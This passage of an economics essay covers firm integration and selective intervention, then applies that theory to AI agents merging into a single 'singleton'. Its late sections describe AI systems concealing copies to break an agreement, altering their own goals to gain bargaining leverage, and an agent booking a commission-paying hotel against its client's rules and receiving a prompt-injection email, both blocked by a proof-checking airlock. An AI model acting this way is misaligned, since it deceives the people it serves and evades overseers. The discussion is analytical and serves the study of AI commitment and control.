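| One firm | 40 | 4 |
| Separate firms, outside price steady at 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Separate firms, outside price between 10 and 70 | 50 | 5 |

When the outside price is steady, separate firms can keep a promise that a merged firm would break. This is another reason why incentives tend to be weaker inside firms. When the price is volatile, the merged firm is better able to keep its promises, which may help explain why businesses so often say they bought a supplier to be sure of their supplies.

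The same condition applies to replication. Suppose the owner promises the workshop exactly the payments it would have earned as an independent firm. The manager would then work as hard as before, and the two businesses would earn what they earned apart. But if somebody broke the promise, they could separate again and still earn the same amount. The merged relationship therefore adds nothing, *V* is zero, and even a small temptation is enough to break it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, prove that this remains true when the parties can also use court-enforced contracts for the part of the work that a court can measure. They assume that the parties can return to separate ownership without loss after a broken promise. If separating caused losses, both sides would have some reason to keep their promises.

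It may be easier for an owner to improve on the market than to copy it. An independent workshop might neglect work that is worth more to the furniture maker than to anyone else, because the price it can get by haggling reflects only part of that value. A patient owner could promise a larger bonus for this work, and the extra profit would give both sides something to lose if the promise were broken. Baker and colleagues describe this as a case where selective intervention works. But the improvement has to be large, because a slight one creates a large temptation to break the promise and hardly any surplus to offset it. A merger that would do only a little better than the market may therefore be impossible to sustain.

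Reputation is also limited because *V* is often private information. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) considers an employer who alone knows how good its alternatives are. If this employer has the bargaining power, it wants to make its alternatives look poor so that workers believe it will pay a generous bonus, and then withhold it.

Keeping a reputation can also distort the decisions that head office was supposed to improve. In standard models, such as Jonathan Levin's in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), the employer only promises and pays money. Barron and Powell let the employer make other decisions too, and find that, to keep its promises believable, it may hire too slowly when demand rises or favour one division in a contest for investment. It never needs to do this if everyone can see how it treats everyone else, but it may if it deals with each manager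 in private.

### Rules and limits on authority

A firm can also give employees less to lobby about. It can promote by seniority, which sometimes puts the wrong person in a job but leaves little reason to flatter the boss. It can keep people who have a stake in a decision away from whoever makes it. Some universities make each school live on its own revenue, so a dean gains little by complaining that another school is richer. Milgrom and Roberts describe Japanese firms that consult employees widely and still avoid much of the lobbying, because lifetime employment and small pay differences leave key employees with little at stake in any one decision.

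All of these safeguards have drawbacks, which Milgrom and Roberts count as influence costs. In the budget example, an even split saves the 24 that the heads would have spent on campaigns but gives up the 15 from using the money well. Powell finds that rigid rules are more useful in integrated firms, because a single boss attracts more lobbying than divided authority does. Firms that adopt such rules may therefore perform worse than other firms even when the rules are the right choice, because the firms that need them most are those where lobbying would do the most damage.

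A rule that head office can cancel at will is only another promise. It becomes more reliable if someone else can enforce it, as with a union contract on layoffs or a law against discrimination. It also helps to set rules long before anyone knows whom they will favour, and to make them slow to change. Otherwise people lobby over the rules instead of the decisions. Milgrom and Roberts compare such rules to constitutional limits on governments, and cite the economic gains that followed when England restrained its monarchs after 1688.

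These protections are most likely to fail when a business is in trouble. In *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue that the prospect of layoffs increases lobbying in firms with several units, as staff in a weak unit press for money and jobs from the rest. By the condition above, promises also weaken then, because a declining business has less future to protect. Selling the unit cuts its staff off from the rest of the firm's money, and Meyer and colleagues think this helps explain why firms often sell their worst performers. In their model, as Powell describes it, decisions can no longer depend on the unit's information after a sale.

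## What the record of real firms shows

If firms tend to sell their worst performers, as Meyer and colleagues suggest, the units they keep will look better than those they sell, even if ownership has no effect on performance. Economists call this the selection problem. Firms choose what to own, so a simple comparison of integrated and independent businesses mixes the effects of integration with the reasons for it.

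### How selection misleads

Suppose a researcher counts late deliveries from 100 upholstery workshops, half of which do easy work and half difficult work. Easy work is late 5 per cent of the time, whoever owns the workshop. Difficult work is late 30 per cent of the time if the workshop is independent, but 20 per cent if a furniture maker owns it. Furniture makers know this, so they buy 40 of the workshops that do difficult work and 10 that do easy work.

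| | Workshops doing easy work | Workshops doing difficult work | Late deliveries overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 (5% late) | 10 (30% late) | 10% |
| Owned by a furniture maker | 10 (5% late) | 40 (20% late) | 17% |

The furniture makers bought the workshops where delays were most likely, so the integrated workshops are late more often than the independent ones, even though integration makes many of these workshops more punctual and none less so.

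Selection can also make integration look better than it is. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, studied American plants whose owners also had a plant at a neighbouring stage of production. These integrated plants produced about 40 per cent more per hour of work than other plants in the same industry, mostly because of which plants firms built or bought. Plants that would become integrated by the next five-yearly census already produced about 22 per cent more per hour than the rest. Becoming integrated raised output per hour by only about 3 per cent, while total factor productivity, which also takes capital and materials into account, fell by about 1 per cent.

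Early studies found that the stock market valued conglomerates, firms that own businesses in several industries, at less than matching sets of independent firms. This discount seemed to show that conglomerates destroy value, but later studies argued that self-selection and poor data could explain it.

Even without selection, a researcher can underestimate a merger's benefit by comparing the merged firm with the buyer alone, instead of with both businesses before the merger. Wernerfelt (2021), in *Diversified Firms*, considers a company that buys a second business to make full use of an advertising team that has time to spare and is hard to hire out by the hour. Suppose the first business earns 10 before and after the merger, while the second earned 6 before it and earns 8 with the team's help. The merger added 2 in total, but the average is now 9, below the 10 the buyer used to earn.

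### Why firms integrate

By 2006 economists had run more than 800 tests of transaction cost theory, and Williamson reports that the results broadly support it. A typical test checks whether firms are more likely to make an input themselves when it is more specialised. Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025), in *What Does Governance Do?*, find the evidence convincing on one point, that firms integrate when they have no competitive market of suppliers.

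These tests are less informative than their number suggests. They measure whether firms integrate but not how well integration works, so they support the theory only if firms mostly choose well. They also do little to distinguish between theories. The property rights theory, for example, also predicts that assets that are useless without each other will have a single owner. Finally, a link between specialised inputs and integration concerns only the benefits of owning more, so it does not explain why firms stop expanding.

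The direction of causation is also uncertain, because specificity is partly a choice. Williamson notes that a firm can redesign a product to need fewer specialised assets, at some loss of performance. A firm that already owns its supplier has less reason to accept that loss, so integration may lead to specialisation as well as the reverse. Bena, Erel and colleagues, in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, found such a pattern by comparing the text of patents. After a completed merger, patents by the acquired firm's inventors became 29 to 47 per cent more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors, relative to a benchmark. Fear of hold-up may have kept the inventors from specialising before the merger, but their new employer may also have told them what to work on.

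The property rights theory predicts that buying a supplier encourages the buyer's investment and discourages the supplier's. An explanation based only on hold-up gives no particular reason to expect the second effect. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors as evidence for both.

Even a single merger can be hard to explain. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either company expected. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher exploited the contract by profiting from the price formula and refusing to build plants beside General Motors' assembly lines. In their view, General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 to escape this hold-up. The case became the standard example of the theory.

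Coase disputed the story in a 2000 article. General Motors had already bought 60 per cent of Fisher in 1919. Coase found no good evidence that Fisher had refused to put its plants where General Motors wanted them, and thought the purchase of the rest had more to do with bringing the Fisher brothers further into General Motors' management. Benjamin Klein defended the hold-up explanation in reply. The dispute weakens the example that economists have used most, but it does not refute the theory, which rests on many other cases.

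Boeing's 787 Dreamliner is a better-documented case of trouble between separate firms, though not of hold-up. Boeing outsourced more of the aircraft than it ever had before. Tadelis and Williamson report that its suppliers were absorbed in their own problems, which led to serious delays from late 2007, and that matters improved when Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009. The case supports the view that common ownership helps a firm coordinate its response to surprises, although the suppliers might have improved anyway with two more years of experience.

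Other historians of business think economists pay too much attention to incentives. Langlois (2003), in *Chandler in a Larger Frame*, explains why Henry Ford made so many of his own parts. Mass production required new ways of making parts quickly and cheaply, but Ford's suppliers were mostly generalists. A radiator supplier, for example, might mainly make tin buckets. Ford could not teach these suppliers the new methods because his own company was still discovering them by trial and error.

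Langlois accepts that incentives matter. Singer, the sewing machine company, replaced independent sales agents with its own offices, and Langlois finds persuasive evidence that the agents had underinvested in selling because other agents would share the benefit. But exclusive territories might have solved that problem. Singer also had to work out how to sell, repair and finance a complicated machine across a whole country, and found this easier to teach to its own staff. If firms integrate because outsiders lack the necessary knowledge, they should have less reason to integrate as that knowledge spreads. Langlois observes that large, vertically integrated firms have indeed lost much of their former dominance.

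### Plants that hardly trade with their own firm

In theories of hold-up and ownership, an owner usually buys a supplier to use what it makes. Atalay and colleagues checked whether integrated plants supply one another. *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?* (2012), an earlier version of their study, uses US government surveys from 1993 and 1997. The sample has about 67,500 yearly observations of plants and 6.3 million shipments. Each plant's owner also had a plant in an industry that buys that type of product. The economists counted a shipment as internal if it went to a ZIP code where the owner had such a plant.

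Almost half of the plants shipped nothing to the rest of their own firm. The median plant shipped less than 0.1 per cent of its output by value within the firm, and a plant at the 90th percentile shipped 38 per cent. About 1 per cent of plants shipped only within their firm. These plants were large, which helps explain why internal shipments made up 16 per cent of the total.

The finding holds up under several checks. The median rises to only 7.2 per cent if every shipment to a county where the firm had a suitable plant is counted as internal. Some firms might need just a small part of what their supplying plant makes, so the economists also measured internal shipments against what the firm's other plants used. The median was still below 1 per cent. In about 300 observations of plants whose purchase had made the buyer vertically integrated for the first time, 68 per cent sent nothing to their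 new owner.

Economists may have formed a misleading picture by studying unusual industries. Atalay and colleagues looked at twelve industries, including cement and oil refining, that feature in a well-known survey of research on vertical integration. The median plant in these industries sent 4.9 per cent of its output to its own firm, which is far more than the median for the whole sample but still very little.

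Atalay and colleagues suggest that firms buy plants to make wider use of management, marketing knowledge and other intangible inputs, which are hard to sell on a market, rather than to obtain the plants' goods. After a change of owner, the share of a plant's sales going to places that only the buyer's firm had served rose from 17.4 to 20.1 per cent. The evidence from products is weaker. The share of sales from products that only the buyer had made fell slightly, from 26.0 to 24.6 per cent, and rises only if one leaves out products that neither firm's other plants made. Wernerfelt's merger data also support the suggestion, since acquired firms moved their spending on advertising and research towards the buyer's pattern.

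Ownership still affects trade. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2017), in *How Wide Is the Firm Border?*, estimate that having one more integrated plant at a destination increases a firm's shipments there as much as a 40 per cent reduction in distance would. Ownership can greatly increase trade between two plants while most plants still sell mainly to outsiders.

The low figures also bear on the selective intervention puzzle. Large firms already own many businesses that trade little with one another, so a lack of such trade is evidently not enough to prevent a merger. But if these businesses share management, their owners are intervening in them.

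### Research after a takeover

The most direct evidence that integration can do harm comes from research on inventors. In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) compared companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers had fallen through. The second group shows how the first might have developed had it stayed independent. The comparison accounts for selection only if the mergers failed for reasons unrelated to research, so Seru read news reports on each failure and kept only cases that seemed to meet this condition, such as deals that collapsed around the stock market crash of 1987.

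Seru measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents. After a takeover, novelty fell by about 60 per cent relative to companies that stayed independent because their mergers failed. The fall occurred in mergers that took the buyer into a new line of business, and was larger when the buyer was a conglomerate that actively moved money between its divisions. Mergers within one line of business had no such effect. This also helps to answer the objection that a failed merger might frighten a company into working harder, because that should have produced a similar gap in those mergers too.

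The impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half. This was not simply because the company's best people left, as many of Tenneco's oil explorers had. Inventors left after the mergers at a similar rate in both groups.

Seru suggests that researchers know far more than head office about a novel project, and may distort what they report if head office could give their money to another division. Senior managers who expect this avoid novel projects. This resembles the lobbying that Milgrom and Roberts describe, and Friebel and Raith's managers who exaggerate to keep their teams. The larger fall under owners that moved money between divisions supports both theories. It does not rule out the other explanations, because such a head office may also control divisions' accounts more closely or overrule them more often. Inventors may also have feared losing part of the gain from their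 ideas, as in the property rights theory. Citations show that the work changed, but they are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A fall in novelty also does not prove that the mergers were mistakes. Seru found no difference between the two groups in stock market value or accounting performance. Buyers also began to do more research through alliances and joint ventures, and about 40 per cent of the fall in novelty occurred where the buyer later did so. They may have moved risky research to places where their control would harm it less. Conglomerates with more novel research also tended to let divisions manage their own research budgets, but firms choose how to set budgets, so the selection problem applies here too.

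Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with failed mergers and likewise found that acquired companies became less innovative. They also found that research productivity, or innovation per dollar spent, rose after mergers. Conglomerates in general spent less on research and got more from each dollar, especially when their divisions used related technologies or a senior executive coordinated their work. Both results can be right, because a buyer might reasonably accept less original research if it costs much less.

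Takeovers seem to do harm outside research as well. Arnold, Milligan and colleagues (2023), in *Job Transitions and Employee Earnings After Acquisitions*, matched Canadian companies involved in mergers to similar companies that were not. The buyers grew, the acquired companies shrank substantially, and profit margins fell at both in the medium run. Matching guards against selection less well than a comparison with failed mergers does, because two companies can have similar accounts while only one has the problems that lead its owners to sell.

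### Truck drivers and flight crews

The difficulty of getting people to take care of machines they do not own is easier to see in trucking than in takeovers, which change many things at once. A driver who owns a truck pays for the wear that bad driving causes, but can also bargain harder with the company that needs the load moved. During the 1980s and 1990s, trucking companies began installing on-board computers that recorded how a truck was driven.

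In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard found that drivers were more likely to own their trucks on long hauls, and that driver ownership declined as on-board computers spread, particularly on those hauls. In a 2000 version, they also reported that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with a computer on board. Ownership had evidently served partly as a substitute for measuring how people drove. Once companies could measure this, they had less need to let drivers own the trucks, and the companies grew larger as a result.

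This supports Williamson's worry about due care and the multitask model, in which the best incentive depends on what an employer can measure. But the same device can move a firm's boundary either way. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, by Baker and Hubbard, examines whether companies shipped goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. Between 1987 and 1997, features that monitored drivers encouraged companies to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers put trucks where they were needed favoured outside carriers.

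The studies compare changes over time, so permanent differences between long and short hauls cannot produce the result. But the companies decided which trucks to equip, so selection is still possible. A company might have bought computers because it already planned to replace owner-drivers with employees.

Airlines provide a test of what an owner gains by making the decisions. Regional airlines operate many of the short connecting flights for which major American carriers such as Delta and United sell tickets. A few of these regionals belong to a major, but most are independent. When bad weather forces an airport to accept fewer landings, the major wants to delay or cancel some flights and give their landing slots to more valuable ones. It can do this freely with flights it controls, but an independent regional has to agree, usually in a hurry, and bears costs while the major gets the benefit.

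In 2010, Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman found that a major airline's own flights had shorter delays at airports where more of its operations were integrated. This fits both Williamson's theory and the property rights theory, because the contracts cannot list every exchange of slots in advance. Hansman and others studied fishing, where a fish processor controlled which plants its boats could sell to. Their study suggests that taking decisions away from a supplier can protect quality.

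Forbes and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of controlling slots from that of managing staff. A major can use any slot it controls on a route to help its other flights there, so they compared flights that the same major sold on the same route, some flown by its own crews and some by a partner's, adjusting for the day and hour. Across 627,822 flights from early 2017, arrival delays were about seven minutes shorter on the major's own flights than on the outsourced ones. The gap widened by about three minutes on days when the authorities restricted landings.

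The airline result does not contradict the claim that integration weakens incentives, because neither group of crews owned its aircraft. The study compares two employers, whereas the trucking studies compare employees with owners. Holmstrom's view of the firm fits the airline result best, since the major airline can supervise its own staff and set their rules but can influence a partner only by paying for results.

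Two cautions apply to this comparison. First, majors fly larger aircraft. The gap in delays remained after an adjustment for size, but no aircraft model appeared in both groups. Regional airlines owned by a major do fly the same models as independent ones, and their flights were also less late in most comparisons, though by a smaller margin. Second, independent regionals save money by avoiding the higher wages that unions have negotiated at the majors. Better-paid staff may work harder or be more experienced, regardless of how well the owner manages them.

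Independent partners could do as well when the relationship was valuable enough. Forbes and colleagues estimated its value from the weather on the routes that a major gave each partner, reasoning that a major would trust the routes with the worst weather only to partners with much to lose. On normal days, these partners' flights were delayed about seven minutes less than other partners' flights, making them about as punctual as the major's own. The measure is indirect, and majors may also give bad-weather routes to partners that are good at flying them. The result is consistent with the theory of relational contracts, and it suggests that earlier studies overstated the benefits of ownership by treating all outside suppliers alike.

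### Firms that tried to hold back

The evidence so far does not settle Hanson's question of whether owners are unable to leave a business alone or just unwilling to. Many buyers clearly do not try, so the takeover studies cannot show what would happen if a buyer seriously tried to change nothing. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala, in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm*, found that buyers sold 27 per cent of the plants they acquired and closed another 19 per cent within three years. Productivity rose at the plants they kept but not at those they sold. Buyers may have kept the plants that were most likely to improve, but they do not seem to have bought businesses just to get bigger.

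Testing selective intervention requires a firm whose managers promise to limit their interventions. Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker, came close in the early 1990s, when it replaced most of its hierarchy with what became known as the "spaghetti organisation". Employees could propose projects and choose which ones to join, much as people choose trades in a market. But senior managers kept the power to overrule them and used it often. In Foss's account, these interventions reduced employees' motivation and made the experiment hard to sustain. Within about a decade, Oticon had returned to a more conventional structure.

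Oticon's managers, like Tenneco's, had good reason to want the experiment to work, so the case suggests that managers are unable, rather than unwilling, to hold back from intervening. But Oticon is only one company, and Foss chose it to illustrate the theory. A growing company might have wanted more structure even if its managers had never meddled. Oticon also had not acquired its project teams from outside. The case therefore shows that managers find it difficult to intervene sparingly, but not that a division must perform worse than the independent firm it used to be.

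Foss has since used game theory to study the problem and finds that a well-behaved head office usually has to pass up some chances to create value. Formal procedures meant to guarantee fair treatment can make matters worse.

Google tried something closer to the original puzzle. *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein, 2010) discusses a TechCrunch report about "autonomous units" inside the company that were to run like independent start-ups. They would need almost no approvals from headquarters, while Google provided lawyers, offices and travel. This is close to Crémer's examples of merged businesses that share only minor services.

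Insiders doubted that it would last. The TechCrunch reporter wrote that buyers usually promise to change nothing and keep their word for a while, until personnel rules, politics and meetings creep in. Scott Masten summed up the credibility problem in a comment under Klein's post: "This time will be different. We promise." Klein wrote the post when the policy was new, so it contains a plan and some predictions but no results. In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, and gave several of its businesses their own chief executives. That made their independence more visible, but the parent company could still take it back.

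## Merging instead of trading: the argument for AI agents

After an ordinary merger, a parent company continues to make decisions. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a merger that would leave neither a parent nor a subsidiary. Companies cannot merge this way, but perhaps AIs could.

### The 2008 argument

Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs.

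Two AIs that want to cooperate have the same choice, but they can merge more completely. They can build a third AI to replace them, transfer all their information and physical assets to it, and leave it to pursue both sets of goals. Dai supposes that each AI's goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. The third AI would maximise a weighted average of the two functions.

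A company that buys another has to keep monitoring its managers. The two AIs would have to check the new one only while building it, to make sure it would pursue the agreed combination of goals. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. Merging would therefore no longer bring a lasting agency cost, while trading would cost as much as before. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single agent in charge of everything.

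Some minds might be unable to merge like this but able to modify themselves. Dai suggested that a group of them could agree to adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. This process might stop short of a singleton, because when only two blocs remain, there is no third party.

The argument leads to one owner of everything, as the selective intervention puzzle does, but it doesn't depend on replication or selective intervention, because no separate business remains.

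### When merging is cheaper

A simple condition, invented for illustration, captures the comparison. Let *C* be the one-off cost of building and checking the new AI, *t* the yearly cost of trading, *a* the yearly agency cost that remains after a merger, and *r* the interest rate. Trading forever costs *t*/*r* in today's money, and merging costs *C* + *a*/*r*. Merging is cheaper if

*rC* + *a* < *t*.

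Suppose *C* is 40, *t* is 3 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| | Yearly cost of merging (*rC* + *a*) | Yearly cost of trading (*t*) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency cost | 2 | 3 | Merging |
| Agency cost of 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | Trading |
| No agency cost, trading costs half as much | 2 | 1.5 | Trading |
| No agency cost, interest rate of 10 per cent | 4 | 3 | Trading |

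Removing the agency cost is therefore not enough to produce a singleton. Two AIs that rarely deal with each other have a low *t* and will stay apart unless merging costs almost nothing. If they might fight, *t* should also include what each spends guarding against the other, which could be large.

In Coase's theory, a firm stops growing because each extra activity makes it harder to manage, and that difficulty continues year after year. For AIs that can merge fully, the main obstacle is the work of merging, which they do only once and which may shrink as they get better at it.

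### What happens to the four promises

Williamson's scheme for a giant firm depends on four promises that nobody can enforce. Crémer attributes the drawbacks of integration to an owner who can still act after signing the contract. Crémer was writing about firms, so extending this explanation to AIs is an inference, but it suggests that the promises stop mattering only if nobody remains who could break them.

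| Promise | After a full merger | If one AI controls another |
|---|---|---|
| The owner lets the unit keep its net receipts | There is no separate unit to receive them | The controller can cut the other AI's computing power or change how it measures results |
| The manager takes due care of the assets | The new AI owns the assets and bears the cost of neglect | The controlled AI may neglect assets that now serve someone else's goals |
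| The owner intervenes only for a joint gain | There is nobody to overrule | The controller can overrule the other AI for its own benefit |
| The owner reports the gain and divides it as agreed | The weights in the new AI's utility function settle the division | The controller can understate the gain |

In a full merger, the original AIs resemble the principal of older contract theory, who writes a contract and then withdraws. But each still needs the other to hand over everything it has. They could design the new AI so that it pursues their joint goals only if both hand everything over. Then neither would gain by waiting for the other to go first.

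Common control is different because both AIs continue to exist with their own goals. All four promises matter again, and the agency cost returns. Even a controller with good intentions would have this problem. Crémer gives the example of a state-owned firm competing with private ones. If the state-owned firm cannot commit in advance to a production policy, the market can serve the public interest less well than a purely private one would.

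A full merger would also remove influence costs, unless the new AI did its work through many copies or subordinate agents that competed for its resources.

### Whether an AI has goals that it can combine

Dai's proposal assumes that an AI's goals can be written as a formula. Dai had previously argued against treating intelligence as only optimisation, and some of an AI's aims, such as answering philosophical questions, may not count as optimisation. Dai answered that once an AI had satisfied those aims, its work on the rest still could.

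Today's leading AIs are neural networks, and their developers do not write a utility function into them. Researchers have looked for one by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that these stated preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares this result with later research on the preferences models reveal through their behaviour, which found only moderate coherence.

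Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences motivate a model to work harder. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's answers. The rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

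A panel of AI judges compared the work without being told which outcome was at stake. Work for an outcome that the model ranked high beat work for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try harder, the resulting work won about 77 per cent of comparisons. The rankings were coherent but apparently did not affect how hard the models worked, so a merger based on those rankings might combine the wrong thing.

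In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to make numerical judgements on a person's behalf, in examples about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. This is weaker evidence about the models' own goals, but an AI that negotiates for a person might use such judgements in a merger.

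These findings are a serious obstacle to merging current models by combining their utility functions. More capable AIs may have clearer goals, and two AIs without explicit utility functions could still train a successor whose behaviour both accept. That would probably raise *C*, since they would have to test the successor in many situations instead of checking a formula. AIs with simple, explicit goals would then find it easier to merge. Company mergers are already easier for a similar reason, because the shareholders on both sides mostly want money and can settle many disagreements by adjusting the price.

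### Choosing the weights

Two AIs with clear utility functions would still have to agree on how much weight each one gets. Suppose one AI wants to restore forests and the other wants to build telescopes, and each can reach a utility of 50 on its own. Together they could carry out any of three plans. The merged AI would choose the plan with the highest weighted sum of their utilities.

| Plan | Forest AI's utility | Telescope AI's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
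|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly forests | 90 | 40 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Somewhat more forests | 80 | 58 | 69 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| Equal shares | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the forest AI gets a weight of 0.7, the merged AI will mostly restore forests. The telescope AI would end up with 40, less than it could get alone, so it will refuse to merge. Both AIs would be better off merging with equal weights, or with 0.6 for the forest AI and 0.4 for the telescope AI. But the forest AI would get 10 more with the 0.6 weight than with equal weights, and the telescope AI would get 12 less. Merging replaces years of haggling over separate deals with one negotiation over everything, which can fail if each AI insists on the weights it prefers.

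The AIs also need a common scale, because multiplying all the forest AI's numbers by ten would describe the same preferences but make forests dominate the sum. An AI could also change its own goals before the negotiation, for instance by ceasing to value any compromise. Inspecting its program would then confirm that it would accept nothing less than its favourite plan. The other AI would need records of its partner's behaviour before the change to detect the trick.

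Less than two months after the original message, Dai found that some AIs would refuse a merger whatever the weights. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes one AI that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Each counts anything less as total failure. Both would fail if they fought a destructive war or split the universe equally, so they have a reason to cooperate.

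If the two AIs gave their goals equal weight, the merged AI would pursue whichever had the better chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a merger that gave each goal about a 50 per cent chance. But under standard decision theory, an agent cannot prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain.

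The AIs could avoid this problem by tossing the coin before they build the new AI and giving it only the winner's goal. They would need to hand over their resources before the toss, because a loser that still held its resources would have a strong reason to back out.

### When the two AIs disagree about the facts

Dai's other example involves a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to either AI, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Separately, each would try its own guess, since the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. Trying one would be worth 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would try neither, and the original AIs would refuse to merge.

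In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what AIs in this position should agree to instead. They consider an agent that acts for two principals and ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. If the principals share beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can fail when the principals' beliefs differ.

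In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

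A robot with fixed weights cannot offer both Alice and Bob 27. It always gives the cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below one-third, splits it if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives it to Alice if her weight is above two-thirds.

The robot should instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, the ratio becomes nine to one in Alice's favour, so she gets the cake. The policy works like a bet that both people expect to win. A merged AI could treat the safe the same way. It could try both guesses, judging each by the beliefs of the AI that proposed it, and credit the contents to whichever AI was right.

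Such bets can eventually leave one side with almost nothing. After three independent observations like the red cake, all in Alice's favour, the ratio would be 729 to one. Bob accepted the policy because he expected to win, but by then he would want to cancel it. Critch and Russell note that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled, and that real principals usually continue to exist alongside their agent. A full merger avoids this danger because the AI that lost the bet no longer exists.

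Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This resembles the common knowledge that Williamson required inside firms, and rival AIs may find it just as hard to achieve.

### Checking the new AI and the old ones

Two AIs could watch every step of a new AI's construction, so Dai was probably right that they would find a new program easier to check than an existing one. But if the new AI is a neural network, they could know exactly how it was built and still not know how it will behave in untested situations. In *AI 2027 Response*, a commentary on a fictional forecast, Gatlen suggests that an advanced AI may be reluctant to create even its own successor without strong guarantees that the successor will share its goals. If so, two AIs planning to merge would each want such guarantees about the merged AI.

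A small chance of error can cancel the benefit of merging. In the earlier example, suppose the new AI has a 2 per cent chance of pursuing the wrong goals, which would lose its makers 1,000. The expected loss of 20 raises *C* from 40 to 60, so merging no longer saves anything. The original AIs also could not correct the mistake once they had shut down, whereas a company can sell a subsidiary that disappoints it.

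Each AI must also be sure that the other has shut down and left no copies running. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge at will. Even today, what looks like one agent is often several instances based on different models. An AI could hand over its known assets and shut down while the other watched, but leave a copy running elsewhere. The merged AI would then give weight to the first AI's goals, while the copy remained free to break the agreement.

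But a hidden copy with no computing power or money could do little harm, so the AIs might need to search only for hidden resources. Those may be easier to find than the copy itself, since computer chips need buildings and electricity. The copy would still be dangerous if it could steal resources later or knew of weaknesses in the merged AI.

In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from early 2026, three remaining rivals do without a trusted third party by designing a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce an agreement that divides up resources. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the rivals need nearly a year to manufacture enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1. Even then, they are not entirely confident that they have built the agreement into its goals. The three AIs continue to exist, so this is not a full merger. The story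 suggests that trustworthy hardware could make up much of *C*, though it is not evidence that AIs would do any of this.

Gatlen doubts that rival AIs would get this far. The original forecast includes a deal that Gatlen finds implausible because the two sides have such unequal power and would struggle to negotiate. Unequal power need not prevent a merger, since the merged agent could give more weight to the stronger AI's goals. But the weaker AI would still have to offer more than the stronger one could expect to take by force.

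### Commitments without a merger

Dai's argument takes the cost of trading as given, but recent research aims to make AIs' promises easier to enforce. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to hold an AI to an agreement without inspecting or trusting it. The AI runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only channel to the outside world. Before the AI can make a payment or send a document, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof, which is easy even if the proof was hard to find, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

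In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The AI may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 payment for the agency.

The AI first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock rejects the booking. Later, the AI receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that too. The Airlock holds the €300 until the AI proves that it has booked the trip and that the consulate has granted the visa, then releases it, so the family cannot withhold the payment and the agency cannot collect it early.

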